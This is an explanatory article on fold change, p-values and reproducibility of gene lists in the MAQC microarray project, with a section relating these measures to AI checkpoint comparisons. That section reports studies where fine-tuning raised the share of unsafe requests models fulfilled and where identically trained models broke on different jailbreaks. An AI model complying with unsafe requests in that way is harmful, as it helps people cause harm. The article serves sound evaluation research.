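# Fold change, p-values and replication in gene studies and in AI checkpoint comparisons

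## What fold change, p-values and replicates are

Fold change and the p-value both measure how strongly two groups of measurements differ. Fold change is the ratio of the two group averages. A p-value is the probability, if there were no true difference, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Biologists use both to pick out, from thousands of genes, those whose activity differs between two kinds of tissue or between treated and untreated animals. In 2006 the MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project, a large collaboration that included scientists from the US Food and Drug Administration, measured the same samples at several laboratories. Ranking genes by fold change gave much the same list at each laboratory, but ranking them by p-value did not. People who compare two versions of an AI model using a few test runs face a similar choice of measure.

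The MAQC project examined why two laboratories can test portions of the same two RNA samples and publish barely overlapping lists of the genes that differ most clearly between them. *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity* (Shi, Jones and colleagues, 2008) recounts several such cases. In one, a single group ran identical RNA on two commercial brands of microarray and obtained lists of 138 and 425 genes, with 11 genes in common. Critics cited such results as evidence that microarrays were unreliable. But Shi and colleagues pointed out that two lists can share a small proportion of their genes even when most of the genes on each list truly differ. This can happen whenever many genes differ. About 4,000 genes differed at least twofold between the two main MAQC samples. If two laboratories each drew 100 genes at random from 4,000 such genes, every gene on both lists would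 truly differ, but the lists would share only two or three genes on average (100 × 100 / 4,000 = 2.5).

### One experiment, thousands of comparisons

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, so the amount of its RNA in a sample indicates how active the gene is. A DNA microarray is a small surface with thousands of microscopic spots, each holding DNA that matches one gene. The laboratory makes fluorescent copies of the sample's RNA and washes them over the surface. The copies stick to the spots they match, and a scanner measures each spot's brightness. Brightness can be used to compare the same gene in two samples, but it is a poor guide to which of two genes is more active within one sample.

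One array gives one reading for each gene it covers, so two samples yield one comparison per gene (12,091 in the analysis by Shi and colleagues). Running more arrays adds readings per gene but no new genes. Studies usually have few of these extra readings, which Murie, Woody and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of small n statistical tests of differential expression applied to microarrays*, attribute to cost and the scarcity of specimens. They warn that this can lead to poor estimates of random error. Making so many comparisons also produces false positives. Rahnenführer, De Bin and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, calculate that 20,000 tests at the conventional threshold would produce about 1,000 of them even if no gene differed.

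A replicate is a repeated measurement, and its meaning depends on what the experimenter repeated. Rahnenführer and colleagues separate technical replicates, which repeat the measuring process on the same subject, from biological replicates, which are measurements of different subjects. Five arrays run with RNA from one rat show how much the assay varies but not how much rats vary, so a claim about rats in general needs several rats. The MAQC replicates were technical. Chen, Hsueh and colleagues (2007) report in *Reproducibility of microarray data* that each type of microarray generally went to three independent sites, and each site measured each sample five times.

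### From readings to a p-value

Biologists usually convert readings to base-2 logarithms before averaging them. The log2 fold change of a gene is then its average log2 level in one group minus its average log2 level in the other. A doubling gives +1, a halving −1 and a fourfold increase +2, so increases and decreases by the same factor have the same size. Some publications instead divide the averages of the raw readings, which can give a noticeably different result for a noisy gene.

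The standard deviation describes how far individual readings scatter around their average. The standard error describes how far the average would scatter if someone repeated the study many times. For a simple average, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readings. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of blood sugar readings from 36 people with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, which makes the standard error 30/√36, or 5 mg/dL. Over 10,000 imagined repetitions of the study, the averages had a standard deviation of 5.01 mg/dL. Measuring four times as many people would halve the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same.

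A difference between two averages has a standard error too. The ordinary two-sample calculation pools the scatter of both groups, on the assumption that the two have the same true variance. For groups A and B, with n_A and n_B readings:

s² = (SS_A + SS_B) / (n_A + n_B − 2)

standard error = √(s²/n_A + s²/n_B)

t = (average of B − average of A) / standard error

Here SS is the sum of the squared distances between a group's readings and the group's average, and s is the pooled standard deviation. The last line is the t-statistic, the observed difference divided by its estimated standard error. If the readings are log2 levels, the numerator is the log2 fold change. A ranking by t can therefore differ from a ranking by fold change only because of the denominator, the noise estimate.

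Converting t to a p-value also requires the degrees of freedom, n_A + n_B − 2, which reflect how many readings went into the noise estimate. If there were no true difference, t would follow a known distribution, and the p-value is the share of that distribution at least as far from zero as the observed t. This assumes that the readings are independent and roughly normally distributed. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. Rahnenführer and colleagues warn against the common mistake of reading the p-value as the probability that there is no true difference. The p-value is calculated by assuming there is none, so it cannot also be the probability of that assumption.

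### Two genes in opposite orders

*A comparison of fold-change and the t-statistic for microarray data analysis* (Witten and Tibshirani, 2007) gives an example with two genes, each with three readings under control and three under treatment. The readings below come from that paper, and the other figures follow from the formulas above. The difference is control minus treatment, so a positive number means a fall under treatment.

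| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control readings | 150, 200, 250 | 101.1, 101.2, 101.3 |
| Treatment readings | 1, 50, 100 | 100.1, 100.2, 100.3 |
| Log2 fold change | 3.52 | 0.014 |
| Pooled standard deviation (log2) | 2.55 | 0.0014 |
| Standard error of the difference (log2) | 2.08 | 0.0012 |
| t-statistic | 1.69 | 12.25 |
| p-value (4 degrees of freedom) | 0.17 | 0.0003 |

Gene 1 has a large and noisy shift. Its log2 levels average 7.61 under control and 4.10 under treatment, which corresponds to an elevenfold fall. The raw averages fall only fourfold, from 200 to about 50. The log2 averages give a larger fall because one treatment reading is 1, which is 0 in log2 units and lowers the treatment average sharply. That reading also causes most of the noise, since the treatment readings run from 0 to 6.64 in log2 units. The standard error is more than half the difference between the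 log2 averages, and the p-value of 0.17 is well short of significance.

Gene 2 falls by about 1%, from 101.2 to 100.2, but its readings within each group are a tenth of a unit apart, so this shift is twelve times its standard error. Gene 1 ranks first by fold change, with a value some 250 times that of gene 2, while gene 2 ranks first by t-statistic and p-value.

### A number, an order and a verdict

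A second laboratory can reproduce a gene's fold change without reproducing its statistical significance. Suppose a gene has a log2 fold change of 1.00 at one laboratory and 0.90 at another, with five readings per group at each. Most people would say that the fold change replicated well. But if the standard errors are 0.40 and 0.43, the t-statistics are 2.50 and 2.09, and the p-values are 0.04 and 0.07. With the usual threshold of 0.05, only the first laboratory reports a significant difference.

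Genes can keep the same ranking even when their measured values change. If a scanner shrinks every log2 fold change by a fifth, the values are wrong but the fold-change ranking is unaffected. When genes have almost equal values, however, trivial changes in those values can reorder them. Genes can also remain significant when their ranking changes. For example, two genes with p-values of 0.0001 and 0.000001 may swap places in the second laboratory and still be significant in both. This matters for reading the literature because a published gene list may be selected by rank, as in "the top 100 genes", or by a significance threshold, as in "all genes with p below 0.001".

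The usual measure of repetition for top-ranked lists is overlap, the percentage of entries that two lists of equal length share. The MAQC analysts called it POG (percentage of overlapping genes). Shi and colleagues filled half of each list with genes more active in one sample and half with genes less active in it, and counted a gene as shared only if both lists gave it the same direction. Two lists of 100 genes that share 30 increases and 20 decreases therefore have an overlap of 50%.

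Overlap depends on the list's cutoff. Order agreement needs no cutoff. It is the probability that two measurements put a pair of things in the same order, which would be 50% by chance. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of this type for language models, called decision accuracy. It is the share of all pairs among 25 training datasets for which a small experiment and the average of three large training runs agree on which dataset is better.

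When every gene has the same number of readings, every gene has the same degrees of freedom, so a larger t-statistic (ignoring its sign) means a smaller p-value. Ranking genes by p-value then gives the same list as ranking them by the size of t. The two rankings can differ if some genes have missing readings, because fewer readings mean fewer degrees of freedom. For example, a t-statistic of 3 corresponds to a p-value of 0.04 with 4 degrees of freedom and 0.017 with 8.

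### Checkpoints, runs and seeds

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts step by step. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, and in a comparison of two models the two checkpoints correspond roughly to the two RNA samples. A test item is a single question or request that an evaluator gives a checkpoint, and an evaluation run is one pass of a fixed checkpoint through a whole set of test items. Answers can change from one run to the next because models usually choose their words partly at random. A recipe is the data and training procedure from which a developer can produce many checkpoints. Magnusson and colleagues use "data recipe" more narrowly, for a body of training text and the choices made in filtering and mixing it. Checkpoints from the same recipe differ in their training seed, the number that fixes the controlled randomness of a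 training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) notes that graphics processors add some randomness that the seed does not control. It also gives separate seeds to pretraining, which produces the base model from a large body of text, and to post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

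Chang and colleagues also measure refusal. They sample 20 answers to each harmful prompt and have a second model, the judge, label each answer as a refusal or not. The non-refusal rate is the share of answers not labelled as refusals, so 15 such answers out of 20 give a rate of 75%.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models further on harmless instructions and answers, and gave each model 440 unsafe requests before and after. The share of requests the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case. The experiment included two kinds of replicate: five evaluation runs of the same checkpoint, and five training runs that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme case, the share fulfilled after four passes through the training data was 73% or 82%, depending on the seed. Some of that gap was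 due to randomness in the answers themselves.

Evaluators normally state such a gap as a difference in percentage points. Here it is 9 points, or about 40 of the 440 requests. They could also give a fold change, but its size would depend on whether they counted fulfilled requests or refusals. In the same set of answers, fulfilled requests rise from 73% to 82%, a factor of 1.12, while refusals fall from 27% to 18%, a factor of 1.5.

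## What the MAQC experiments found about ranked gene lists

In 2003 Tan and colleagues measured the same RNA on three commercial brands of microarray and listed the genes that changed significantly on each. The lists contained 185 different genes in total, and only four appeared on all three. An article in *Science* cited the study extensively the next year. Other comparisons found similarly little overlap. Shi and colleagues mention two groups who searched for genes specific to stem cells, using the same brand of array and similar designs. Each group listed about 200 genes, and the lists had six in common.

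Perkel's *In Search of Microarray Standards* attributes the MAQC project to critical papers of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had a practical reason to take part. *The FDA's Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies* (Xu, Thakkar and colleagues, 2016) reports that when agency scientists tried to reproduce drug companies' analyses of submitted gene data, they found that even slight changes in statistical method could change the results substantially.

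### A second look at the four shared genes

Tan's team compared human pancreatic cells grown in a serum-rich medium with cells that had spent 24 hours without serum. They used three independently grown pairs of cultures as biological replicates. They also ran the RNA from one pair three times on each brand of array, or platform, as technical replicates. The platforms came from Affymetrix, Agilent and Amersham, and 2,009 genes had a match on all three.

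Shi, Tong and colleagues (2005), in *Cross-platform comparability of microarray technology*, reanalysed these data and found two main causes of the poor agreement. One was that the Affymetrix data were unusually noisy, which limited how well they could agree with data from other platforms. When Shi and colleagues took the top 100 genes by fold change from each technical replicate, two Affymetrix lists shared only 13% of their genes on average, compared with 62% for Agilent and 76% for Amersham.

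The other cause was how Tan's team had chosen the genes. Their published comparison counted every gene that passed a significance threshold, however small its fold change, so the lists differed in length. Shi and colleagues instead tried three ranking rules for choosing 100 genes from each platform, 50 with increased activity and 50 with decreased activity. They did this with all 2,009 genes, then with the 537 left after they dropped the dimmest half on each platform, whose readings probably reflect background noise more than gene activity.

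| Ranking rule | Genes shared by all three platforms (2,009 candidates) | Genes shared by all three platforms (537 brighter candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| p-value | 6 | 19 |
| Fold change | 14 | 39 |
| SAM | 20 | 34 |

SAM (Significance Analysis of Microarrays) ranks genes by a t-statistic with a constant added to its denominator. In either set, less than one gene on average would appear on all three lists by chance alone.

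The best-known figure from the reanalysis is 39 shared genes out of 172, about ten times the proportion that Tan's team reported. Only part of that improvement came from the ranking rule. Switching from p-values to fold change roughly doubled the number of shared genes, while dropping the dim genes roughly tripled it under either rule. In the full, noisier set, fold change did worse than SAM.

Two genes illustrate how each ranking can go wrong. Of the genes that increased on the Affymetrix arrays, the one with the smallest p-value rose by only 12%. Its log2 ratios in the three pairs of cultures were 0.162, 0.162 and 0.158, so close together that the p-value was 0.00008. The same gene fell by 7% on Amersham, where it ranked 1,621st of 2,009 by p-value, and rose by 3% on Agilent, where it ranked 1,785th. Ranking the Affymetrix genes by fold change would have put it at around 900th, far too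 low for any short list.

Another gene had the eleventh-largest increase on Affymetrix, averaging about fivefold. But its three log2 ratios were 2.90, 0.07 and 4.06, and the other platforms showed increases of only 1.2-fold and 1.7-fold. The gene ranked highly because fold change doesn't account for scatter among the three ratios. Its p-value of 0.19 was some reason to doubt the increase.

### How the project tested the rankings

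For a clearer test, the MAQC organisers needed well-run laboratories, more replicates and RNA that everyone could share. They prepared large quantities of two commercial RNA samples. Sample A was a universal human reference, blended from several human cell lines, and sample B came from human brain. They also mixed A and B in a 3:1 ratio to make sample C and in a 1:3 ratio to make sample D.

The whole project covered seven microarray platforms and three other technologies, according to *Reproducibility of microarray data*. The 2008 analysis by Shi and colleagues used the five commercial platforms that cover the whole genome. The design had three laboratories per platform, each testing four samples with five technical replicates, for a total of 300 arrays (5 × 3 × 4 × 5). The laboratories followed standard procedures from sample preparation to data processing. The analysts matched genes across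 platforms by the DNA sequences on the arrays, which left 12,091 genes common to all five.

Each laboratory could then calculate a fold change and a t-test for every gene from its own ten arrays, five for A and five for B. Shi and colleagues compared six ways of turning these numbers into a list:

- rank by fold change alone
- rank by fold change, after removing genes that miss a p-value cutoff of 0.05
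- rank by fold change, after removing genes that miss a p-value cutoff of 0.01
- rank by p-value alone
- rank by p-value, after removing genes with less than a 2-fold change
- rank by p-value, after removing genes with less than a 1.4-fold change

They scored each pair of lists by overlap, counting only genes that changed in the same direction on both. If the rankings and directions were random, the expected overlap would be half the percentage of genes selected. For a list of 100 genes out of 12,091, that is 0.4%. For a list of all 12,091, it is 50%, because every gene would be on both lists but half would have opposite directions. Chance therefore adds much more to the overlap of lists with several thousand genes than to that of short lists.

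### Agreement between laboratories

When two laboratories using the same platform ranked genes by fold change, their lists of 20 genes or more overlapped by close to 90% on most platforms. When they ranked genes by p-value, the overlap was between 20% and 40% for lists of up to 100 genes, and it approached 90% only for lists of several thousand.

For a list of 100 genes, two laboratories would share about 90 if they ranked by fold change and 20 to 40 if they ranked the same data by p-value. Even 20 to 40 is some 50 to 100 times the overlap expected by chance, so the p-value rankings contained information. They were useful for separating differing genes from the rest, but not for reliably selecting the same 100 out of thousands. The two rules converge on long lists partly because a list of several thousand genes has room for most of the roughly 4,000 that differed at least twofold, in any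 order.

Within a single laboratory, only about half of the top 500 genes by fold change were also in the top 500 by p-value. Switching between these ranking rules would therefore change a laboratory's list more than keeping fold change and sending the samples to another laboratory.

Shi and colleagues also tried removing genes that the arrays could not reliably detect at both laboratories. Overlap rose by only two or three percentage points, and the gap between the ranking rules remained. In Tan's data, a similar filter had made more difference than the choice of ranking rule. The MAQC measurements were much cleaner, so there was less for a filter to remove.

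### Agreement between technologies

Lists from different platforms overlapped less, because platforms carry different stretches of DNA for the same gene and pick up different stray signals. Ranking by fold change gave overlaps of around 70–85%, depending on the pair of platforms. Ranking by p-value again gave much lower overlaps. Filtering out undetectable genes raised the fold-change overlaps by about 5 to 10 percentage points.

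When a rule combined fold change with a p-value, the high overlap came from ranking by fold change. Fold-change rankings had high overlap with or without a p-value cutoff. P-value rankings had low overlap even when Shi and colleagues first removed all genes with less than a twofold change, because about 4,000 genes passed that filter and still had to be ranked by p-value.

All these platforms are microarrays and might share some errors, so the project also measured 906 of the genes with TaqMan assays, a form of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). PCR repeatedly copies a chosen stretch of DNA, and the speed at which the copies accumulate indicates how much there was at the start. Biologists often use it to confirm array results one gene at a time. Among genes that both technologies could detect, the fold-change lists from arrays and PCR overlapped by 80–85%. Without this filter, the overlap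 was about 5 percentage points lower. Ranking by p-value again gave markedly less overlap, especially on short lists. Chance overlap is higher with only 906 candidates, but it would still be only about 5.5% between lists of 100.

In each of these tests, every laboratory compared two samples on its own equipment before analysts compared results across laboratories, which removes a large source of disagreement. Xu and colleagues describe a later phase of the project that used RNA sequencing, which reads and counts fragments of RNA instead of measuring brightness. When different laboratories sequenced the same sample on the same platform, as many as 10,000 genes passed a statistical test for a difference, although the true number was zero. But when each laboratory measured the difference between two samples, the results were quite consistent. If a laboratory's readings for a gene are too high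 by the same factor in both samples, the factor cancels out of the ratio. This also helps the t-statistic, so the poor repeatability of the p-value rankings must come largely from the t-statistic's noise estimate.

### A comparison that suited fold change

Hundreds of genes differed more than tenfold between samples A and B, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the data may therefore be atypical of ordinary experiments. The top 100 genes by fold change came from the far end of a very wide range, where a small measurement error rarely moves a gene off the list.

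The replicates also had little noise. Each laboratory remeasured the same tube of RNA, and its readings for a typical gene varied by only about 10%. *Performance comparison of two microarray platforms to assess differential gene expression* notes that the project studied technical variability, not a biological question. Low noise makes a ranking by fold change more reliable. A ranking by p-value remains unreliable because thousands of genes are far beyond any usual significance threshold, and their order depends heavily on which ones happened to get a low noise estimate from five readings.

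The mixtures made for a harder test. If a gene's level in B is r times its level in A, then mixing the samples in the project's proportions gives

level in D / level in C = (1 + 3r) / (3 + r)

A fourfold difference between A and B becomes a 1.9-fold difference between the mixtures C and D. A tenfold difference becomes 2.4-fold, a hundredfold difference becomes 2.9-fold, and no gene can exceed threefold. The largest differences therefore end up close together. A gene that differs tenfold between A and B is easy to rank below one that differs a hundredfold, but modest noise can reverse their order between C and D.

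Overlap between laboratories was much lower for C against D, where the differences were small, than for A against B, whichever rule the analysts used. Fold change still gave consistently higher overlap than p-values, but the 90% figure did not hold. A laboratory studying a subtle effect should not expect its list to repeat that well just because it ranks genes by fold change.

Sequencing data show a similar pattern. In an experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, scientists gave each rat one of 15 chemicals and measured gene activity in its liver with both microarrays and RNA sequencing. The stronger a chemical's effect, the better the two technologies agreed on which genes had changed. Agreement was also higher for highly active genes, at about 75%, than for weakly active ones, at about 35%, which microarrays measure less accurately.

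### Rats instead of reference samples

*Rat toxicogenomic study reveals analytical consistency across microarray platforms* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2006) extended the project to a more realistic experiment with biological replicates. It used 36 RNA samples from rats treated with the plant toxins aristolochic acid or riddelliine, or with the herb comfrey.

*Comparison of gene expression profiles altered by comfrey and riddelliine* describes one such experiment. For 12 weeks, one group of rats ate food containing 8% comfrey root and another received riddelliine by stomach tube five times a week. The researchers took liver RNA from six rats in each treated group and from six untreated rats. In a t-test on data like these, the noise estimate includes differences between rats as well as assay variability.

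Guo and colleagues ran each of their 36 samples on four platforms. Lists ranked by fold change were again more reproducible than lists ranked by p-value, and more reproducible than lists ranked by SAM. When the researchers combined a fold-change ranking with a lenient p-value cutoff, the platforms agreed better on which biological functions and pathways the chemicals had affected. For a toxicologist, those effects may matter more than the names of particular genes.

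This result answers the objection that fold change gave more consistent lists only because the MAQC replicates were technical. But each platform measured RNA from the same 36 samples. If one rat in a treated group reacted unusually strongly, it raised that group's average on all four platforms, and the fold-change lists agreed partly because they all included that rat's RNA. The experiment tested whether the list holds up when the platform changes. A laboratory that treated new rats would get different averages, so repeating the experiment with new animals is a more demanding test.

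Tan's data show that repeating an experiment with newly grown cells can considerably reduce the overlap between fold-change lists. On the Amersham arrays, lists of 100 genes from repeated runs of the same RNA overlapped by 76% on average. Lists from separately grown cultures overlapped by only 44–49%, even though the cells were of the same type and had the same treatment. Shi and colleagues suspected large variations in how Tan's team had grown the cells or prepared the RNA, so the overlap might fall less in a more careful experiment.

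### The recommended rule

Shi and colleagues proposed, as a baseline practice, ranking genes by fold change with a "non-stringent" p-value cutoff, rather than by fold change alone. An analyst runs a t-test on every gene and discards the genes that miss a lenient threshold, such as the 0.05 or 0.01 that they tried on the MAQC data. The analyst then ranks the remaining genes by the size of their fold change and takes as many from the top as the study needs.

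In this rule, the fold-change ranking makes the list repeatable, and the p-value cutoff is meant to limit false positives. When the data are clean, the cutoff changes little because most genes with a large fold change pass it. It matters more in noisy data, where it would remove a gene like the one in Tan's study that appeared to rise fivefold but had a p-value of 0.19.

The p-value cutoff has to be lenient because Shi and colleagues found that stricter thresholds made gene lists less reproducible. A gene that barely passes a threshold of 0.00001 at one laboratory can easily miss it at another, where the analyst then discards the gene before looking at its fold change.

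Another practical advantage of ranking by fold change is that two analysts who scale the same data differently still get the same order. Some arrays scan brighter than others overall, and analysts often correct for this by multiplying all the readings on an array by one number. In log2 units, this adds the same amount to every gene on that array, so every gene's log2 fold change shifts equally. But the correction also changes how much each gene's readings vary between arrays in the same group, which can reorder the p-values.

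Statisticians criticized the proposal, but the FDA's scientists stood by it. Ten years later, Xu and colleagues still listed fold-change ranking combined with a lenient p-value cutoff among the project's important results.

Shi and colleagues let the exact cutoffs depend on the study's purpose. Someone looking for a few dependable biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or an exposure, could require a large fold change and a low p-value, while someone mapping a network of interacting genes could relax both and accept more false positives. A minimum fold change excludes small changes in a gene's activity, even though these can be biologically important. For example, a twofold minimum would exclude a gene that reliably rises by 20%, even if many laboratories had confirmed the rise.

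## Why small samples disturb a p-value ranking more than a fold-change ranking

Suppose every gene has the same number of readings. If the readings also varied by the same known amount for every gene, the t-statistic would divide every log2 fold change by the same number, so ranking by fold change and ranking by p-value would give identical lists. The two rankings can therefore differ only because some genes' readings truly vary more than others', or because the laboratory has misjudged how much they vary.

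Murie and colleagues point out that variability is partly specific to each gene, even after analysts transform the data to equalize it. *Intensity dependent estimation of noise in microarrays* reports that measurement noise changes with the brightness of a gene's signal.

If one gene is twice as noisy as another in every laboratory, its t-statistic for the same fold change will be lower in every laboratory, so the p-value lists will differ from the fold-change lists but agree with each other. The p-value lists changed from laboratory to laboratory, so the noise estimates must have changed too. Some of that change could be real, if different laboratories have trouble measuring different genes. But with five readings per group, chance alone changes the estimates a great deal.

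### How far off a noise estimate can be

A laboratory judges a gene's noise from the scatter of a few readings. If the readings are normally distributed with true variance σ², the pooled variance s² is correct on average, but its own standard deviation is

σ² × √(2/ν)

where ν is the degrees of freedom. Five readings in each of two groups give ν = 8, so the standard deviation of the variance estimate is half of the quantity that the laboratory is trying to estimate. *A gene selection method for GeneChip array data with small sample sizes* compares this with a single estimate averaged over all the genes on the array. If the genes share the same true variance, averaging over 12,091 of them cuts the error from 50% to about 0.5%.

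Shi and colleagues give 0.15 as a typical standard deviation for log2 readings in the MAQC data. With five readings per group, 95% of the estimates of such a gene's standard deviation would fall between 0.08 and 0.22. About one gene in a hundred would get an estimate below 0.07, which would make its t-statistic more than twice what the true standard deviation would give. Among 4,000 genes, that would affect about 40 genes.

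Shi and colleagues work through the consequences for a gene that truly differs fourfold, so that its true log2 fold change, d, is 2. With σ = 0.15 and n = 5 readings per group, the measured log2 fold change has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2/n) = 0.15 × √0.4 ≈ 0.09

Two standard deviations either side of the true value run from a 3.5-fold to a 4.5-fold difference.

For the t-statistic, the starting point is the true difference measured in standard errors:

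δ = d / (σ × √(2/n)) = 21.08

If the laboratory knew σ, the statistic would vary around 21.08 with a standard deviation of 1. Because the laboratory has to estimate σ, the statistic follows a non-central t-distribution instead, with

mean of t = c × δ

variance of t = ν/(ν − 2) + (ν/(ν − 2) − c²) × δ²

Here c is a correction that depends only on the degrees of freedom, ν. It equals √(ν/2) × Γ((ν − 1)/2) / Γ(ν/2), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. With 8 degrees of freedom, c is 1.108, so the mean is 23.35 and the standard deviation is 6.96. The mean exceeds 21.08 because halving the noise estimate doubles t, whereas raising the estimate by half lowers t by only a third.

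The range within two standard deviations of the mean is 9.43 to 37.27, which corresponds to p-values from about 0.00001 to 0.0000000003. So the same gene, measured equally carefully each time, can have p-values that differ by a factor of more than 10,000, while its fold change stays between 3.5 and 4.5.

The standard deviation of the log2 fold change is the same whether the gene differs twofold or a hundredfold. But the standard deviation of t grows with the size of the effect. For a gene that differs twofold, Shi and colleagues calculate a mean of 11.68 and a standard deviation of 3.62, about half the figures for the fourfold gene. When the true difference is very large, the standard deviation of t is a fixed percentage of its mean, and the percentage depends only on the number of readings:

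| Readings per group | Degrees of freedom | Standard deviation of t, as a share of its mean (large effects) | Standard deviation of log2 fold change (σ = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 52% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 8 | 29% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 18 | 18% | 0.07 |
| 30 | 58 | 10% | 0.04 |

With only two readings per group, the variance of t is infinite, because the noise estimate can come out arbitrarily close to zero.

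Errors of 29% are enough to reorder genes whose true changes are far apart. If one gene differs eightfold and another fourfold, each with five readings per group and the same true noise, their log2 fold changes are 3 and 2, and random error would almost never reverse that order. But their t-statistics come out in the wrong order about one time in seven, when the noise estimate for the eightfold gene is at least about 1.5 times the estimate for the fourfold gene.

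The MAQC data fit this account. When Shi and colleagues plotted each gene's result at one laboratory against its result at another, the log2 fold changes agreed much more closely than the t-statistics. They also tried SAM, whose added constant limits the effect of a noise estimate that is very small by chance. On the Affymetrix arrays, SAM lists overlapped far more than ordinary t-test lists, and nearly as much as fold-change lists.

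Other researchers reached similar conclusions about the noise estimate in *Towards the uniform distribution of null P values on Affymetrix microarrays*, which argues that microarray statistics work best when analysts ignore or suppress each gene's own standard error. If no gene differs, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating all the genes on an array as draws from one normal distribution produced p-values much closer to this even spread than ordinary t-tests did.

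Using one noise figure for every gene ignores that some genes really are noisier than others. *Intensity dependent estimation of noise in microarrays* instead estimates noise from hundreds of genes of similar brightness.

More replicates also help. *A close examination of double filtering with fold change and t test* simulated 1,000 genes, 100 of which truly differed, with 30 replicates per group. The ordinary t-test produced about as few false discoveries as methods that combine information across genes. The paper attributes this to the more reliable noise estimate that 30 replicates give.

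### Which of the differing genes reach the list

A noisy t-statistic would do less harm if only a few genes differed. Those genes would still have much larger t-statistics than the rest, so each laboratory would find most of them. When thousands of genes differ, which ones make a short list depends partly on the noise estimates.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a p-value cutoff of 0.00001. A gene that truly differs fourfold almost always passes, while one that differs twofold passes about 70% of the time. Two laboratories would therefore disagree about the twofold gene roughly 40% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42). If they used a fold-change cutoff of 3.5 instead, both would exclude it almost every time.

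A fold-change cutoff has borderline genes too. With the same noise and five readings per group, genes whose true difference is between about 3.1-fold and 3.9-fold have between a 5% and a 95% chance of passing a cutoff of 3.5. For the p-value cutoff, the borderline range is about 1.4-fold to 2.5-fold. That range is wider and usually contains many more genes, because modest changes are more common than large ones.

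A fold-change ranking replicates well only when the true changes vary widely across genes, as they did between samples A and B. If 4,000 genes all had the same true change and the same noise, the top 100 by t would be mostly those with the lowest noise estimates. A second laboratory would get new estimates and select almost entirely different genes. The top 100 by fold change would be equally arbitrary, because it would contain the genes whose measurement errors most inflated their change.

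Researchers cannot tell directly from real experiments whether the genes on a p-value list truly differ, so Shi and colleagues also simulated data in which they knew which genes did. In the simulation modelled on samples A and B, lists ranked by p-value contained hardly any false positives, but they overlapped by no more than about 10%, even with 500 genes on each. Lists ranked by fold change overlapped by about 95% when replicate readings varied by 10%, by about 75% when they varied by 35%, and by between 20% and 30% when they varied by 100%, an exceptionally high level of noise.

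The real p-value lists overlapped more than the simulated ones. One possible reason is that some genes are less noisy than others at every laboratory, which would make the p-value rankings more alike.

The same problem arises in the search for biomarkers. *Analyzing biomarker discovery* describes work by Ein-Dor and colleagues, who drew different subsamples from a single dataset and obtained different sets of genes. Many genes correlated with the patients' outcomes, and the measured strength of each correlation depended on which patients were in the subsample. Shi and colleagues note that selecting genes by correlation coefficient is much like selecting them by t-statistic.

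P-values can also fail to rank genes simply because many genes tie, as Shi and colleagues found with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. This test uses only the order of the readings, so it needs no estimate of their variance. But with five readings in each group, there are only 252 ways to divide the ten ranks between the groups, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Every gene whose five readings in one group all exceed its five readings in the other gets that value, whether it differs twofold or a hundredfold. Shi and colleagues had to break the ties at random, and the resulting lists agreed poorly.

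### Reliability and order agreement

How well two laboratories' rankings agree depends on the reliability of their measurements. Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of measurements that comes from true differences and not from noise:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If two laboratories measure the same genes, with independent errors of the same size, reliability is also the expected correlation between their results.

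For normally distributed values and errors, reliability also determines the order agreement for a pair of genes picked at random:

order agreement between two measurements = 1/2 + arcsin(reliability) / π

order agreement between one measurement and the truth = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability) / π

Each laboratory orders the two genes by the sign of the difference between their measured values, and the correlation between the two laboratories' differences equals the reliability. Two normal quantities with mean zero and correlation r have opposite signs with probability arccos(r)/π, so they have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Setting r to the reliability gives the formula for agreement between the laboratories. Setting r to the square root of the reliability, which is the correlation between one measurement and the true value, gives the formula for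 agreement with the true order.

| Reliability | Two measurements agree on the order | One measurement gives the true order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 83% |
| 0.90 | 86% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 97% |

With a reliability of 0.5, each laboratory is wrong about one pair in four, but the two disagree about one pair in three because each makes its own mistakes. These figures assume that the laboratories' errors are independent. A shared error would make them agree more often without bringing either closer to the truth.

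A rough model of the MAQC data shows how much the noise estimate can reduce reliability. In the model, true log2 changes are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about a third of genes differ at least twofold, as they did between samples A and B. Every gene has a true noise of 0.15 and five readings per sample.

Among genes that differ at least twofold in this model, the log2 fold change has a reliability of about 0.95, and the t-statistic has one of just under 0.5. The figure for t is for its logarithm, ignoring its sign, because errors in the noise estimate multiply t instead of adding to it. Taking logarithms does not change the ranking. The formula gives an order agreement of about 90% for fold change and 66% for t. These are approximations because the true changes of genes selected for a twofold difference are not normally distributed.

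Reliability also depends on which genes the analyst compares. Across all the genes in the model, with increases counted as positive and decreases as negative, even the t-statistic has a reliability of about 0.9. Two laboratories using t-tests would usually agree on which genes rose and which fell. They would disagree mostly about the order of genes that had all clearly changed, and that order determines which genes make a short list.

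The model also accounts for the lower overlap between laboratories that compared the mixtures C and D. Mixing shrinks the true differences but not the measurement error. For the same genes, the reliability of log2 fold change therefore falls from about 0.95 to a little over 0.7, and the reliability of t falls from just under 0.5 to about 0.35.

### How much a single p-value varies

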